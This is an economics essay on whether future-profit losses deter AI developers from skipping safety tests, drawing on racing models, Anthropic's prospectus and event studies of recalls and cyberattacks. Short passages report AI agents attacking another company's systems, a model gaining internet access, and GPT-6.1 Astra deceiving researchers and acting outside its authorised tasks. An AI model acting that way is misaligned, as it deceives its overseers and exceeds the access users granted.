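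The assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe model holds for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety checks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could not take the model back after release. A firm that can't withdraw its model gains much less from experimenting on the public, which makes testing first more attractive.

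### When a catastrophe hits every developer

In that model, a firm that stays out of the market is safe from its rival's mistakes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a worse case, in which a catastrophe hurts everyone, whoever causes it. Firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but delays arrival.

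Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, each firm expects to lose rather than gain from somebody's reaching general AI, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method and reaches a similar result, finding that under some conditions firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money by doing so.

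The two firms in Choi and colleagues' model can be too slow as well as too fast, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concentrate on excessive speed. Resources also matter more in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but it increases the danger when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore make a market with many firms safer and a market with few firms more dangerous.

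A potential loss does little to deter a developer if being careful wouldn't prevent it. Suppose a disaster would destroy all of a developer's future profits, but two equally reckless rivals are just as likely to cause one. By being careful, the developer would remove only part of the risk to its business and would give up its chance of winning. In the formula, *L* would be 100%, but *q* would be only the reduction in risk from the developer's own tests.

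It is less clear how much one firm can achieve by holding back. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if a firm in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, however, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one developer adopts the pace that would suit the whole industry, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the result is much less safe than a common rule. Three racing developers in this model take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would extend this to 69 months.

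Gan attributes most of the difference in pace to the contest for the prize. But his figures are illustrative, and he chose the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at the speed he had assumed. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how strong the contest actually is. His point about common rules depends less on them, because a rule that slows every developer gives nobody a head start.

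Firms may sometimes pause without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and can stop. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if their systems are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if their systems are far beyond it.

### Shorter tests and a dropped pledge

Real developers have behaved in ways that fit both a weak bond and a strong one. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. Investing.com's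 summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the company was also putting fewer resources into testing and reducing risks.

METR's experience partly supports this. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* reports that METR had three weeks to evaluate o3, which OpenAI released that month, and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further capabilities. METR also tested an earlier version of the model. When a former employee made a similar complaint, OpenAI said that such earlier versions were "basically identical" to the ones it released.

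For the developer in the running example, six months of testing would cost $780 million and one week $30 million. That difference gives a company under pressure from Google, Meta and xAI a reason to shorten its tests, but there are other possible explanations for the shorter tests. Testers knew much less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from a later model, and those who have automated their work can do more in a week. The time that outside testers get may also differ from the time that the company spends on testing. The people who spoke to the Financial Times thought the process had become less thorough, which is evidence against it having merely become more efficient, although some of them may have known only their own part of it.

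Anthropic's change of policy is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns a promise rather than a particular test. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Fear of losing customers to rivals during a pause could explain this, but so could a concern only for safety, if the company believed that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. Gan's result somewhat supports that belief. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result counts against it, since a believable promise to slow down may slow rivals too. But Anthropic could rewrite its promise whenever it liked, so rivals perhaps had little reason to rely on it.

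Anthropic still delays products, as the postponement of Mythos shows. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as offering to slow down if the whole industry does. That condition would protect Anthropic from losing its place to a rival, but a developer would also ask for it if it thought that stopping alone did no good.

### Training pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI has also accepted delays. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked another company's systems, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

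The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It also barred internet access during this training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

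At the invented developer's $30 million a week, an 11-day pause would cost about $47 million if it delayed the next release by the full 11 days. It might cost less, because researchers can do other work during the pause. Fear of losing customers could explain the pauses, but so could fear of lawsuits or regulators, or alarm at having lost control of a model. Some of these motives would apply even to a company with no reputation to protect.

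The shelved release is better evidence about the bond, because OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model was supposed to be better at completing tasks without help, but in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI scrapped the release because the model fell short of the company's safety standards.

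Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision in late September and gave no new release date. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

Customers would have noticed many of these faults. An agent that opens files without permission and then gives a false account of its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI may have held it back for much the same reason a software company holds back a program that crashes. The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little revenue, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and could go on selling it. And the company was under close scrutiny, so a failure would have been unusually damaging.

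The same company could sensibly shorten its tests and still shelve a model that failed them, because the risk of losing future revenue is a stronger deterrent once a test has found a fault. If a repair would lower the risk by 25 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the developer makes it unless releasing first would gain more than 2.5% of its future profits. A gain of 0.5% would therefore be enough to make the developer skip the tests, but if it had already run them and found the fault, it would still make the repair.

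## Estimating the future profits at stake

No developer publishes *V*, the future profits it would lose if customers stopped trusting it. Outsiders usually see revenue and valuation instead, and both tend to be larger than *V*. An investor who uses either figure in the condition for testing will overestimate how much the developer has to lose.

### From revenue and valuation to *V*

Suppose the invented developer takes in $30 billion a year. It spends $15 billion on computing capacity and $5 billion on costs that vary with sales, such as commissions and customer support, which leaves the $10 billion profit of the base case. If every customer left, it would lose $30 billion of revenue a year, but it would also stop paying the $5 billion in sales-related costs, and it could rent out its computing capacity. If the rent covered the full $15 billion, the developer would be only $10 billion a year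 worse off.

A valuation is closer to *V*, because share prices reflect expected future profits. It also includes things that the shareholders would still own after the customers had gone. If the developer's shares are worth $75 billion in total, and it has $15 billion in the bank and $10 billion of chips that other companies would readily buy, *V* is the remaining $50 billion. (An analyst would add back any debts, because lenders have a claim on the same profits.)

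Cheap computing contracts can inflate a valuation in the same way. A developer that has locked in chips at $2 an hour when the going rate is $3 could sublet them and make $1 an hour even if its models had no customers. Investors will pay for that advantage, but a safety failure wouldn't take it away, so it isn't part of the bond.

### Anthropic's accounts

The best public material for an estimate is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with US regulators on 26 October, and in later amendments. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*.

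Very little of this was profit. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the only profitable quarter of the six in the October filing. In the third quarter it lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, a margin of minus 3%, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Yet Mowshowitz, writing before the full results came out, cites a Bloomberg report of an "adjusted" margin of plus 11%. An estimate of *V* based on a profit margin therefore depends on which costs the margin leaves out.

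The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but about $94.3 billion of it is a revaluation that used no cash, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion, and the company records an $8 billion loss because the note is a liability. This kind of loss grows when investors expect more future profit, so it suggests, if anything, that *V* has gone up.

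Without the revaluation, the loss is still nearly $10 billion. Operating results for the second and third quarters add up to a small profit, so this loss must come from the first quarter or from items outside the company's operations. But Mowshowitz estimates that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. By the end of September the company had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026).

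Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November, so *V* can also be estimated from their market price. On 3 December they reached a record $122.18, which valued the company at about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The company itself had received about $91.6 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic a Millionaire-Maker Stock at These Valuations?* (2026). Added to the September balance, that makes roughly $250 billion of cash, before fees and spending since. Subtracting this cash from the market value leaves about $1.4 trillion, a rough estimate of *V* as investors saw it that day.

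Published valuations don't all count the same shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* includes employees' options and restricted shares, which is why it gives a valuation of $1.75 trillion for the first day, when the share price was $97.17. With those shares included, the company would be worth about $2.2 trillion at the record price.

If the invented developer's other figures applied to Anthropic, a *V* of $1.4 trillion would make the bond worth $2.8 billion for each release. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter averaged about $2.6 billion every two weeks. The profit from releasing two weeks sooner would therefore hardly be enough to make skipping the tests worthwhile, and a lasting first-mover advantage would have to make up the difference.

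There are good reasons to distrust the $1.4 trillion estimate, though. With an interest rate of 10% and a 10% yearly chance of displacement, it implies profits of about $280 billion a year. Anthropic's most profitable quarter, multiplied by four, comes to less than $4 billion. Almost the whole bond therefore consists of profits the company has yet to show it can make. The estimate is also very unstable. At the low of $73.85 that CNA gives for 25 November, the same calculation puts *V* at about $735 billion, so *V* nearly doubled in eight days.

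A share price also measures what investors expect to lose, but investors don't decide on releases. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can choose most of the board, are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and their special shares carry no right to profits. They may want thorough tests for other reasons, but the loss of $1.4 trillion wouldn't make them any poorer. The threat of losing future profits deters executives and employees who own ordinary shares from skipping tests.

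OpenAI is harder to assess. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), but Financial Express found that it had still published no comparable accounts by mid-November. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, would say only that the company would consider a listing in the future, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*.

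Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock compensation. Investors nevertheless valued the company at $1.25 trillion. The bond can still be large despite today's loss, but it depends on investors continuing to fund the company until the profits arrive.

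Comparing the two companies by revenue would be misleading because they record some partner sales differently. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through certain cloud marketplaces, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. This could make a large difference, because 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*.

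### What long computing contracts do to the bond

The table of Anthropic's contractual obligations was blank in the October prospectus and in five earlier confidential amendments, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out. The first public amendment, Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, followed on 2 November and put the total at $895.4 billion, plus an estimated $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About half falls due by the end of 2030, and much of the rest runs to 2045. The press had earlier reported at least $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of that or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity.

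Such contracts can make a safety failure more expensive for the developer. Suppose a failure costs the invented developer 20% of its $30 billion revenue, or $6 billion a year, while its commissions and support costs fall by $1 billion. If it can rent out the idle fifth of its computing capacity at full price, it recovers another $3 billion, so profit falls from $10 billion to $8 billion, which is the 20% loss in the base case. If it can't rent out that capacity, profit falls by $5 billion. The developer then loses half of all future profits, and the bond rises from $100 million to $250 million.

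Taylor says there is a shortage of computing power, so a single developer in trouble could probably find someone to take the capacity, if its contracts let it sublet. It would struggle to do so if demand had fallen for every developer at once.

The contracts also leave no room for revenue to fall short. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of the $68 billion Anthropic would take in annually at its third-quarter rate. International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* reports that $70.7 billion of commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, which is more than all of that revenue.

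Anthropic has enough cash to pay for that year several times over, so it isn't close to insolvency. But it needs to grow to meet its commitments. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would total about $289 billion, while commitments over the same period come to $451.6 billion. Covering the $163 billion gap would use about two-thirds of its cash, not counting staff pay.

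A developer close to insolvency may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Suppose the hypothetical developer will run out of money unless its next model impresses investors, and will be worth $50 billion if it survives. Each percentage point added to its chance of survival is then worth $500 million. In the base case it was $40 million better off testing, so it would now skip the tests if releasing two weeks sooner raised its chance of survival by more than 0.08 percentage points. A failure might still ruin it, but that prospect deters its owners less because they expect to lose the company anyway if the launch goes badly.

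Fixed commitments, such as computing bills, can make future profits a stronger or weaker deterrent, depending on how much cash the developer has. They make losing customers more costly for a company with plenty of cash, but they give a company that is running out a reason to risk skipping tests. A board can find out which applies by asking how many months the company could pay its computing bills if revenue fell by 20%.

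### How competition and displacement shrink *V*

The developer in the example tests as long as *V* is at least $30 billion, since 0.2% of that is $60 million. Less profit each year or a shorter expected life can take it below that level:

| Case | Yearly profit | Yearly chance of displacement | *V* | Expected loss from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $10 billion | 10% | $50 billion | $100 million |
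| Competition halves profit | $5 billion | 10% | $25 billion | $50 million |
| Displacement becomes likelier | $10 billion | 40% | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Both | $5 billion | 40% | $10 billion | $20 million |

If *S* stays at $60 million, the developer skips the tests in every row except the first. Whether *S* stays there depends on what reduces future profits. Competition that halves all profits may also halve what the new model would earn in its first two weeks. *S* would then be about $30 million, and with $50 million at stake the developer would still test. Competition can also raise *S* if customers leave for a rival during the delay. A higher chance of displacement doesn't lower *S*, because the developer still makes $10 billion a year until it is displaced. A two-week head start is therefore worth as much as before, but the developer has fewer years of profit to lose. A regulator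 should therefore worry more about a market where the leader changes every year than about one where margins are thin but the same firms survive.

It is hard to say how likely displacement is for a real developer. Most of Anthropic's revenue, 79% in the first nine months of 2026, comes from customers who pay for what they use and can cut their spending without cancelling anything. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models was weaker relative to its rivals', though he says seasonal effects may have contributed.

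That suggests customers respond quickly to a better model elsewhere. Still, 47% in three months is far from displacement, and Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Taylor expects some companies to fail. He thinks the industry is in a bubble and compares it to the dotcom years, when many companies collapsed although the internet succeeded.

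Profit growth raises the estimate. If the invented developer's profit grew by 5% a year, *V* would be $10 billion divided by 0.15, or about $67 billion. The formula doesn't work for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because growth above 20% a year would make *V* infinite. An analyst then has to forecast profits year by year until growth slows, and most of *V* will come from the years that are hardest to forecast.

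### When one release is expected to decide the race

A seller with a known closing date has no reason to behave well in its last year and therefore, as Klein and Leffler showed, none in earlier years either. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) makes the same point about agreements that no court or other outsider enforces. Each side keeps such an agreement only while it expects to gain more by continuing than by breaking it, so the agreement holds only if there is always some chance of another exchange.

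Some people in AI expect one developer to build systems good enough to improve themselves, and to pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. This would be similar to a last exchange, although no company would be closing. The winner would lose few customers after a failure because they would have nowhere else to go, and the other developers would have no customers left. Either way, a developer's future business would no longer depend on how carefully it tested the model that decided the race.

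Suppose the managers in the example think there is a 40% chance that the next release will settle things in this way. The bond then deters them only in the other 60% of cases, so its value falls from $100 million to $60 million, which equals what they gain by skipping. If they put the chance any higher, they skip the tests. The prize for winning adds to the incentive to skip. If winning is worth $500 billion, and skipping raises the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, *S* rises by $500 million.

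According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems build better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That is his paraphrase, and expecting to fall behind without a technology is a weaker belief than expecting that technology to end the competition. Anthropic has also signed contracts for computing capacity that run to 2045, which fits a company that expects to sell AI for decades, but a company that expected to win outright would want the capacity too.

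The winner also has a reason to be more careful. It would own an enormous business, which a disaster could destroy even if no customer could leave. A fault might also outlast the model it started in. Anthropic warned investors that self-improving models could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. A developer that takes this seriously has a strong reason to test before the decisive release, but that reason is to prevent an accident and has little to do with customers' opinions.

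### Evidence from banks and airlines

Nobody has tested whether AI developers with more future profit take fewer risks. The closest test comes from banking. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why American banks, which had rarely failed for decades after the Depression, began failing in large numbers in the 1980s. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is worth a lot when the law keeps competitors out, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. Keeley hypothesised that growing competition had made charters less valuable, and that banks took more risk because they had less to lose.

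In a hypothetical bank, the owners have put in $5 million and depositors $95 million, and the government insures the deposits. The owners can make safe loans or take a gamble that gains or loses $15 million with equal probability. With safe loans, they keep their $5 million and the charter. If they gamble and win, they have $20 million and the charter. If they lose, they have neither, and the insurer covers the $10 million still owed to depositors. Leaving the charter aside, gambling is worth an average of $10 million to them, and safe loans are worth $5 million. But gambling also gives them a 50% chance of losing the charter, so they make safe loans only if the charter is worth more than $10 million.

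Keeley studied large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s. He measured the value of a bank's charter by comparing the market value of its assets with their book value, since a bank worth far more than its book value has something valuable that the books leave out. He then looked at two signs of risk. One was the owners' capital relative to the bank's assets. The other was the interest the bank paid on deposits above the insurance limit, because uninsured depositors demand more from a bank they think might fail. Banks with more valuable charters had more capital relative to their assets and paid less interest on these deposits, as his hypothesis predicted.

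The evidence from interest rates is more convincing than the evidence from capital. His measures of charter value and capital both depend on the bank's share price, so they would tend to rise together even if owners behaved no differently. Good management may also make banks both more valuable and safer, without one causing the other. And deposit insurance made gambling unusually attractive to bank owners, because someone else had promised to pay if the gamble failed. AI developers have no such insurer, although a developer that causes more damage than it can pay for also leaves others to cover part of the costs.

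*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) is more closely related to product safety. Rose used records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's profit margin predicted its later accidents and incidents, allowing for differences such as the kind of routes it flew. Airlines with lower margins later had higher accident rates. The relationship was clearest among the smaller carriers, so it may be weak evidence about the largest firms in an industry.

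Rose measured recent profit, which isn't the same as *V*. An airline that is losing money may cut corners because it has little future profit to protect, or because it can't afford the maintenance. OpenAI loses billions every quarter but can still raise money, so if a shortage of cash caused the accidents, its losses are no reason to expect careless testing until investors stop funding it. Airlines also work under safety inspectors, and if profits affect safety even there, they may affect it more where nobody inspects. But an AI failure, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed or hurt only people who aren't the developer's customers, so a developer could have large future profits and little fear of losing them.

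## Estimating how much business a failure costs

A traced failure costs the developer a share *L* of its future profits, which is 20% in the base case. Each percentage point of *L* adds $5 million to the bond. The developer gains $60 million by skipping the tests, so it runs them only if *L* is at least 12%.

*L* depends on how many customers leave and how long they stay away. The developer expects to earn about a third of its $50 billion in the next two years. If a fifth of its customers left after a failure and all came back two years later, it would lose about $3.3 billion, or 6.6% of *V*. The bond would then be worth $33 million, too little to make testing worth its cost.

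### How an event study works

Researchers can rarely see which customers a company lost after a failure, so most look at its share price instead. If investors are reasonably well informed, the price reflects the profits they expect, and a fall on bad news measures how much of those profits they think the company has lost. An event study tries to separate the fall caused by the news from price changes with other causes.

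The researcher first predicts how the shares would have moved without the news. The simplest prediction is the average daily return over some earlier period. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, used a period of 229 trading days that ended shortly before each event. Other methods adjust for how the whole market moved that day. The actual return minus the predicted one is the abnormal return. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over two or three days, in case the news leaked early or investors reacted late, and then average over many events so that the effects of unrelated news cancel out.

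The invented developer's shares are worth $75 billion, of which $50 billion is *V*. Suppose that when a failure becomes public, the shares fall 15% on a day when they should have risen 1%. The abnormal return is minus 16%, a loss of $12 billion. Refunds, repairs, fines and legal fees will cost $2 billion. The researcher subtracts these direct costs because they aren't lost business, and fines and compensation already count in *D*. The remaining $10 billion is the estimate of lost reputation, equal to 13% of the share value and 20% of *V*.

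The estimate can be too low or too high. If investors already thought a failure was 10% likely, the share price had fallen by a tenth of the loss before the news, so the researcher sees only the other nine-tenths. But Bromiley and Marcus point out that one product recall can make investors expect more recalls. The shares then fall by more than this recall costs, even if no customer leaves.

### Recalls and air crashes

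The best-known event study of product safety, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), examined recalls of drugs and cars. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated that a company's value falls by twelve times the direct costs of a recall, according to *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020). On that estimate, most of the loss comes from damage to the company's reputation. They concluded that shareholders' losses were enough to deter carmakers from selling hazardous cars.

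Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the results for cars and challenged them. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) raised further doubts. They collected 147 major recalls by the four large American carmakers, from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, and kept the 91 that the Wall Street Journal had not hinted at beforehand. The carmakers' shares lost 0.64% over the day of the announcement and the day before, but gained 1.11% about a week later. Investors may have overreacted at first, or the rebound may be a fluke. The clearest losses came in 1977–78, when the regulator was enforcing the rules vigorously, and were to Ford and to Chrysler, which was in danger of bankruptcy.

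Managers also have to notice the losses to be deterred by them. Bromiley and Marcus found that the company's shares did better than predicted in about 40% of recalls, and that the newspaper carried other stories about the company on 64% of the announcement days. An engineer or product manager, who sees only a few recalls in a career, could easily conclude from looking at them one at a time that investors didn't mind.

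Sales figures also leave the cost of a failure uncertain. In 1978 Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos, small cars with dangerous fuel tanks. Bromiley and Marcus estimate that it lost between $1 million and $98 million in profit on sales. The low figure is based on a finding that sales usually drop 5% for a month after a recall. The high figure is based on Ford selling 33,000 fewer Pintos the next year and paying its dealers $65 million in bonuses to sell the rest. The estimated cost of the whole recall runs from $33.8 million to $150.8 million. Bromiley and Marcus put Ford's gain from selling the defective car, after lawsuits, at between $5.3 million and $21 million. On these estimates, the chance of a recall needed to deter Ford was somewhere between 4% and 62%.

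Jovanovic combined Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate with records of later recalls to estimate what reputation is worth. In his model, a recall wipes out a company's reputation, which then gradually recovers until the next recall. He estimates that reputation made up about 8.3% of the value of American makers of transport equipment between 1978 and 2007. Even at twelve times the direct costs of a recall, he finds the loss too small to make companies as careful as they should be.

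A company that has lost some of its reputation has less left to protect. Jovanovic cites research on eBay, where sellers' sales dropped after their first bad rating and further bad ratings came faster, which suggests that they took less care. After three traced failures that each cost the invented developer 20% of its remaining future profits, *V* would be $25.6 billion and the bond $51 million, so the developer would stop testing.

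Estimates for ordinary consumer goods are higher than Bromiley and Marcus's for cars. The Cato Institute's *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety* cites losses of 5.4% to 6.9% of net worth from recalls under the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, and attributes part of them to damaged reputation.

Air crashes are a better test of how much business a failure loses, because insurance pays most of an airline's direct costs but doesn't cover lost passengers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Airlines' shares fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with the crash's harm to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation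 Deregulation and Safety*, put the average fall in share value at $4.5 million and the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

If the invented developer lost 15% of a month's revenue, its profit would fall by about $310 million, even if it couldn't rent out any idle computing capacity. *L* would be 0.6% and the bond about $3 million. Passengers may return quickly because they blame a crash on bad luck or trust the inspectors. An AI developer's customers may be less forgiving if they think its next model will have the same fault.

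### Failures of AI services

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value, and small firms' shares fell more than large firms'. Recent failures lowered value more than older ones, which may mean that investors now take AI failures more seriously.

The effect also varied with the kind of failure, and was largest for accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This is roughly the order one would expect if customers punish the failures they can see for themselves. A customer who gets a wrong answer often finds out, while one who gets an unfair decision may never learn how the system treated other people. A developer worried about its share price would therefore work on accuracy first, which is a problem for anyone relying on customers to enforce safety tests.

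The study covers companies that offer AI services, and most of these probably buy or adapt their models. It couldn't have included Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither had publicly traded shares in 2024. The results are therefore better evidence that AI failures can cost a company business than of how much a frontier developer would lose.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. The study covered only five firms, so the average may be a poor guide to what a typical firm loses. If four of them had lost 5% and the fifth 85%, the average would also be 21%, though no firm's loss would have been close to that. If 21% were typical, a bond of the size in the base case would be realistic. The study also found that firms with incidents had a higher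 risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without. The incidents may have caused this, but firms already in trouble may also run their AI systems badly, and investors may have been selling the shares for other reasons.

### The dispute over cyberattacks

Researchers have many more cyberattacks to study than AI failures, and cyberattacks resemble some of the failures that AI testing is meant to prevent. Researchers still disagree about whether cyberattacks hurt share prices.

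Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 incidents at listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. On average, a company lost $309 million of market value on the day the news came out and $619 million over three days. The loss was larger when the attack was severe, when an influential outlet such as the Financial Times reported it, and when it was the company's first. Companies with stronger data privacy systems also lost more, perhaps because investors had expected better of them. If the same is true of AI, a developer that advertises its safety has a higher *L* than one that doesn't.

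*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, covers the same years and finds no reliable effect overall. The researchers narrowed 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. The average loss over three days was between 0.7% and 0.9%, close to earlier findings. By the usual test, a loss of that size would count as reasonably good evidence of a real effect.

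Maréchal and colleagues argue that the usual test overstates the evidence for two reasons. Share prices swing more when there is dramatic news, so a given fall is more likely to be due to chance than on a quiet day. Similar companies' shares also tend to move together, so the 167 incidents provide less information than they would if they were independent. In one version of their analysis, correcting for both problems reduced the test statistic from about 1.9 to 0.7. Researchers normally look for about 2.

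After the correction, the estimated average loss is no smaller, but the true average could be zero or a good deal larger than 0.9%. In dollars, Maréchal and colleagues' uncorrected losses are higher than Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's. They total $277 billion, or about $1.7 billion per incident, but the median for American-listed firms was only $123 million, so a few very large companies evidently account for most of the total. The two teams also drew their incidents from different databases, so the correction may not be the only reason their results differ.

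Data breaches are the exception. Maréchal and colleagues estimate the average loss from a breach at 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, and this result passed their tests. But they examined eleven types of incident, so there is a fair chance that one would look significant by luck. Their estimate for healthcare companies, a 5.2% loss, is even less reliable because it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and another of their methods gives a gain.

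The range of estimates matters a great deal for the invented developer. The table treats the whole fall in each study as lost business and applies it to the developer's $75 billion share value:

| Evidence | Fall in share value | Implied *L* | Value of the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car recalls (Bromiley and Marcus) | 0.64% | 1% | $5 million |
| All cyberattacks (Maréchal and colleagues) | 0.8% | 1.2% | $6 million |
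| Data breaches (Maréchal and colleagues) | 1.3% | 2% | $10 million |
| Consumer goods recalls (Cato Institute) | 5.4–6.9% | 8–10% | $41–52 million |
| AI incidents at five financial firms (Durongkadej and colleagues) | 21% | 32% | $158 million |

The developer tests only if a traced failure would reduce its share value by at least 8%, not counting direct costs. Only the study of five firms gives a loss that large. But most recalls and cyberattacks are minor, and *L* is meant to describe a serious failure. An analyst should therefore look for cases as severe as the failure in question, though there will be few.

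### When the customers are other companies

When travellers blame a travel agency for its chatbot's bad advice, the agency's losses reduce the AI developer's revenue only if the agency pays less for the model or stops using it.

Tsoy (October 2026) models how much of the loss reaches the developer. A single developer first decides how much to spend on making its AI model safer, then bargains with each of its business customers over the fee. The customers can add safety training using data from their own work, and finally they compete with one another for sales. More training makes accidents rarer, though each extra round helps less than the one before.

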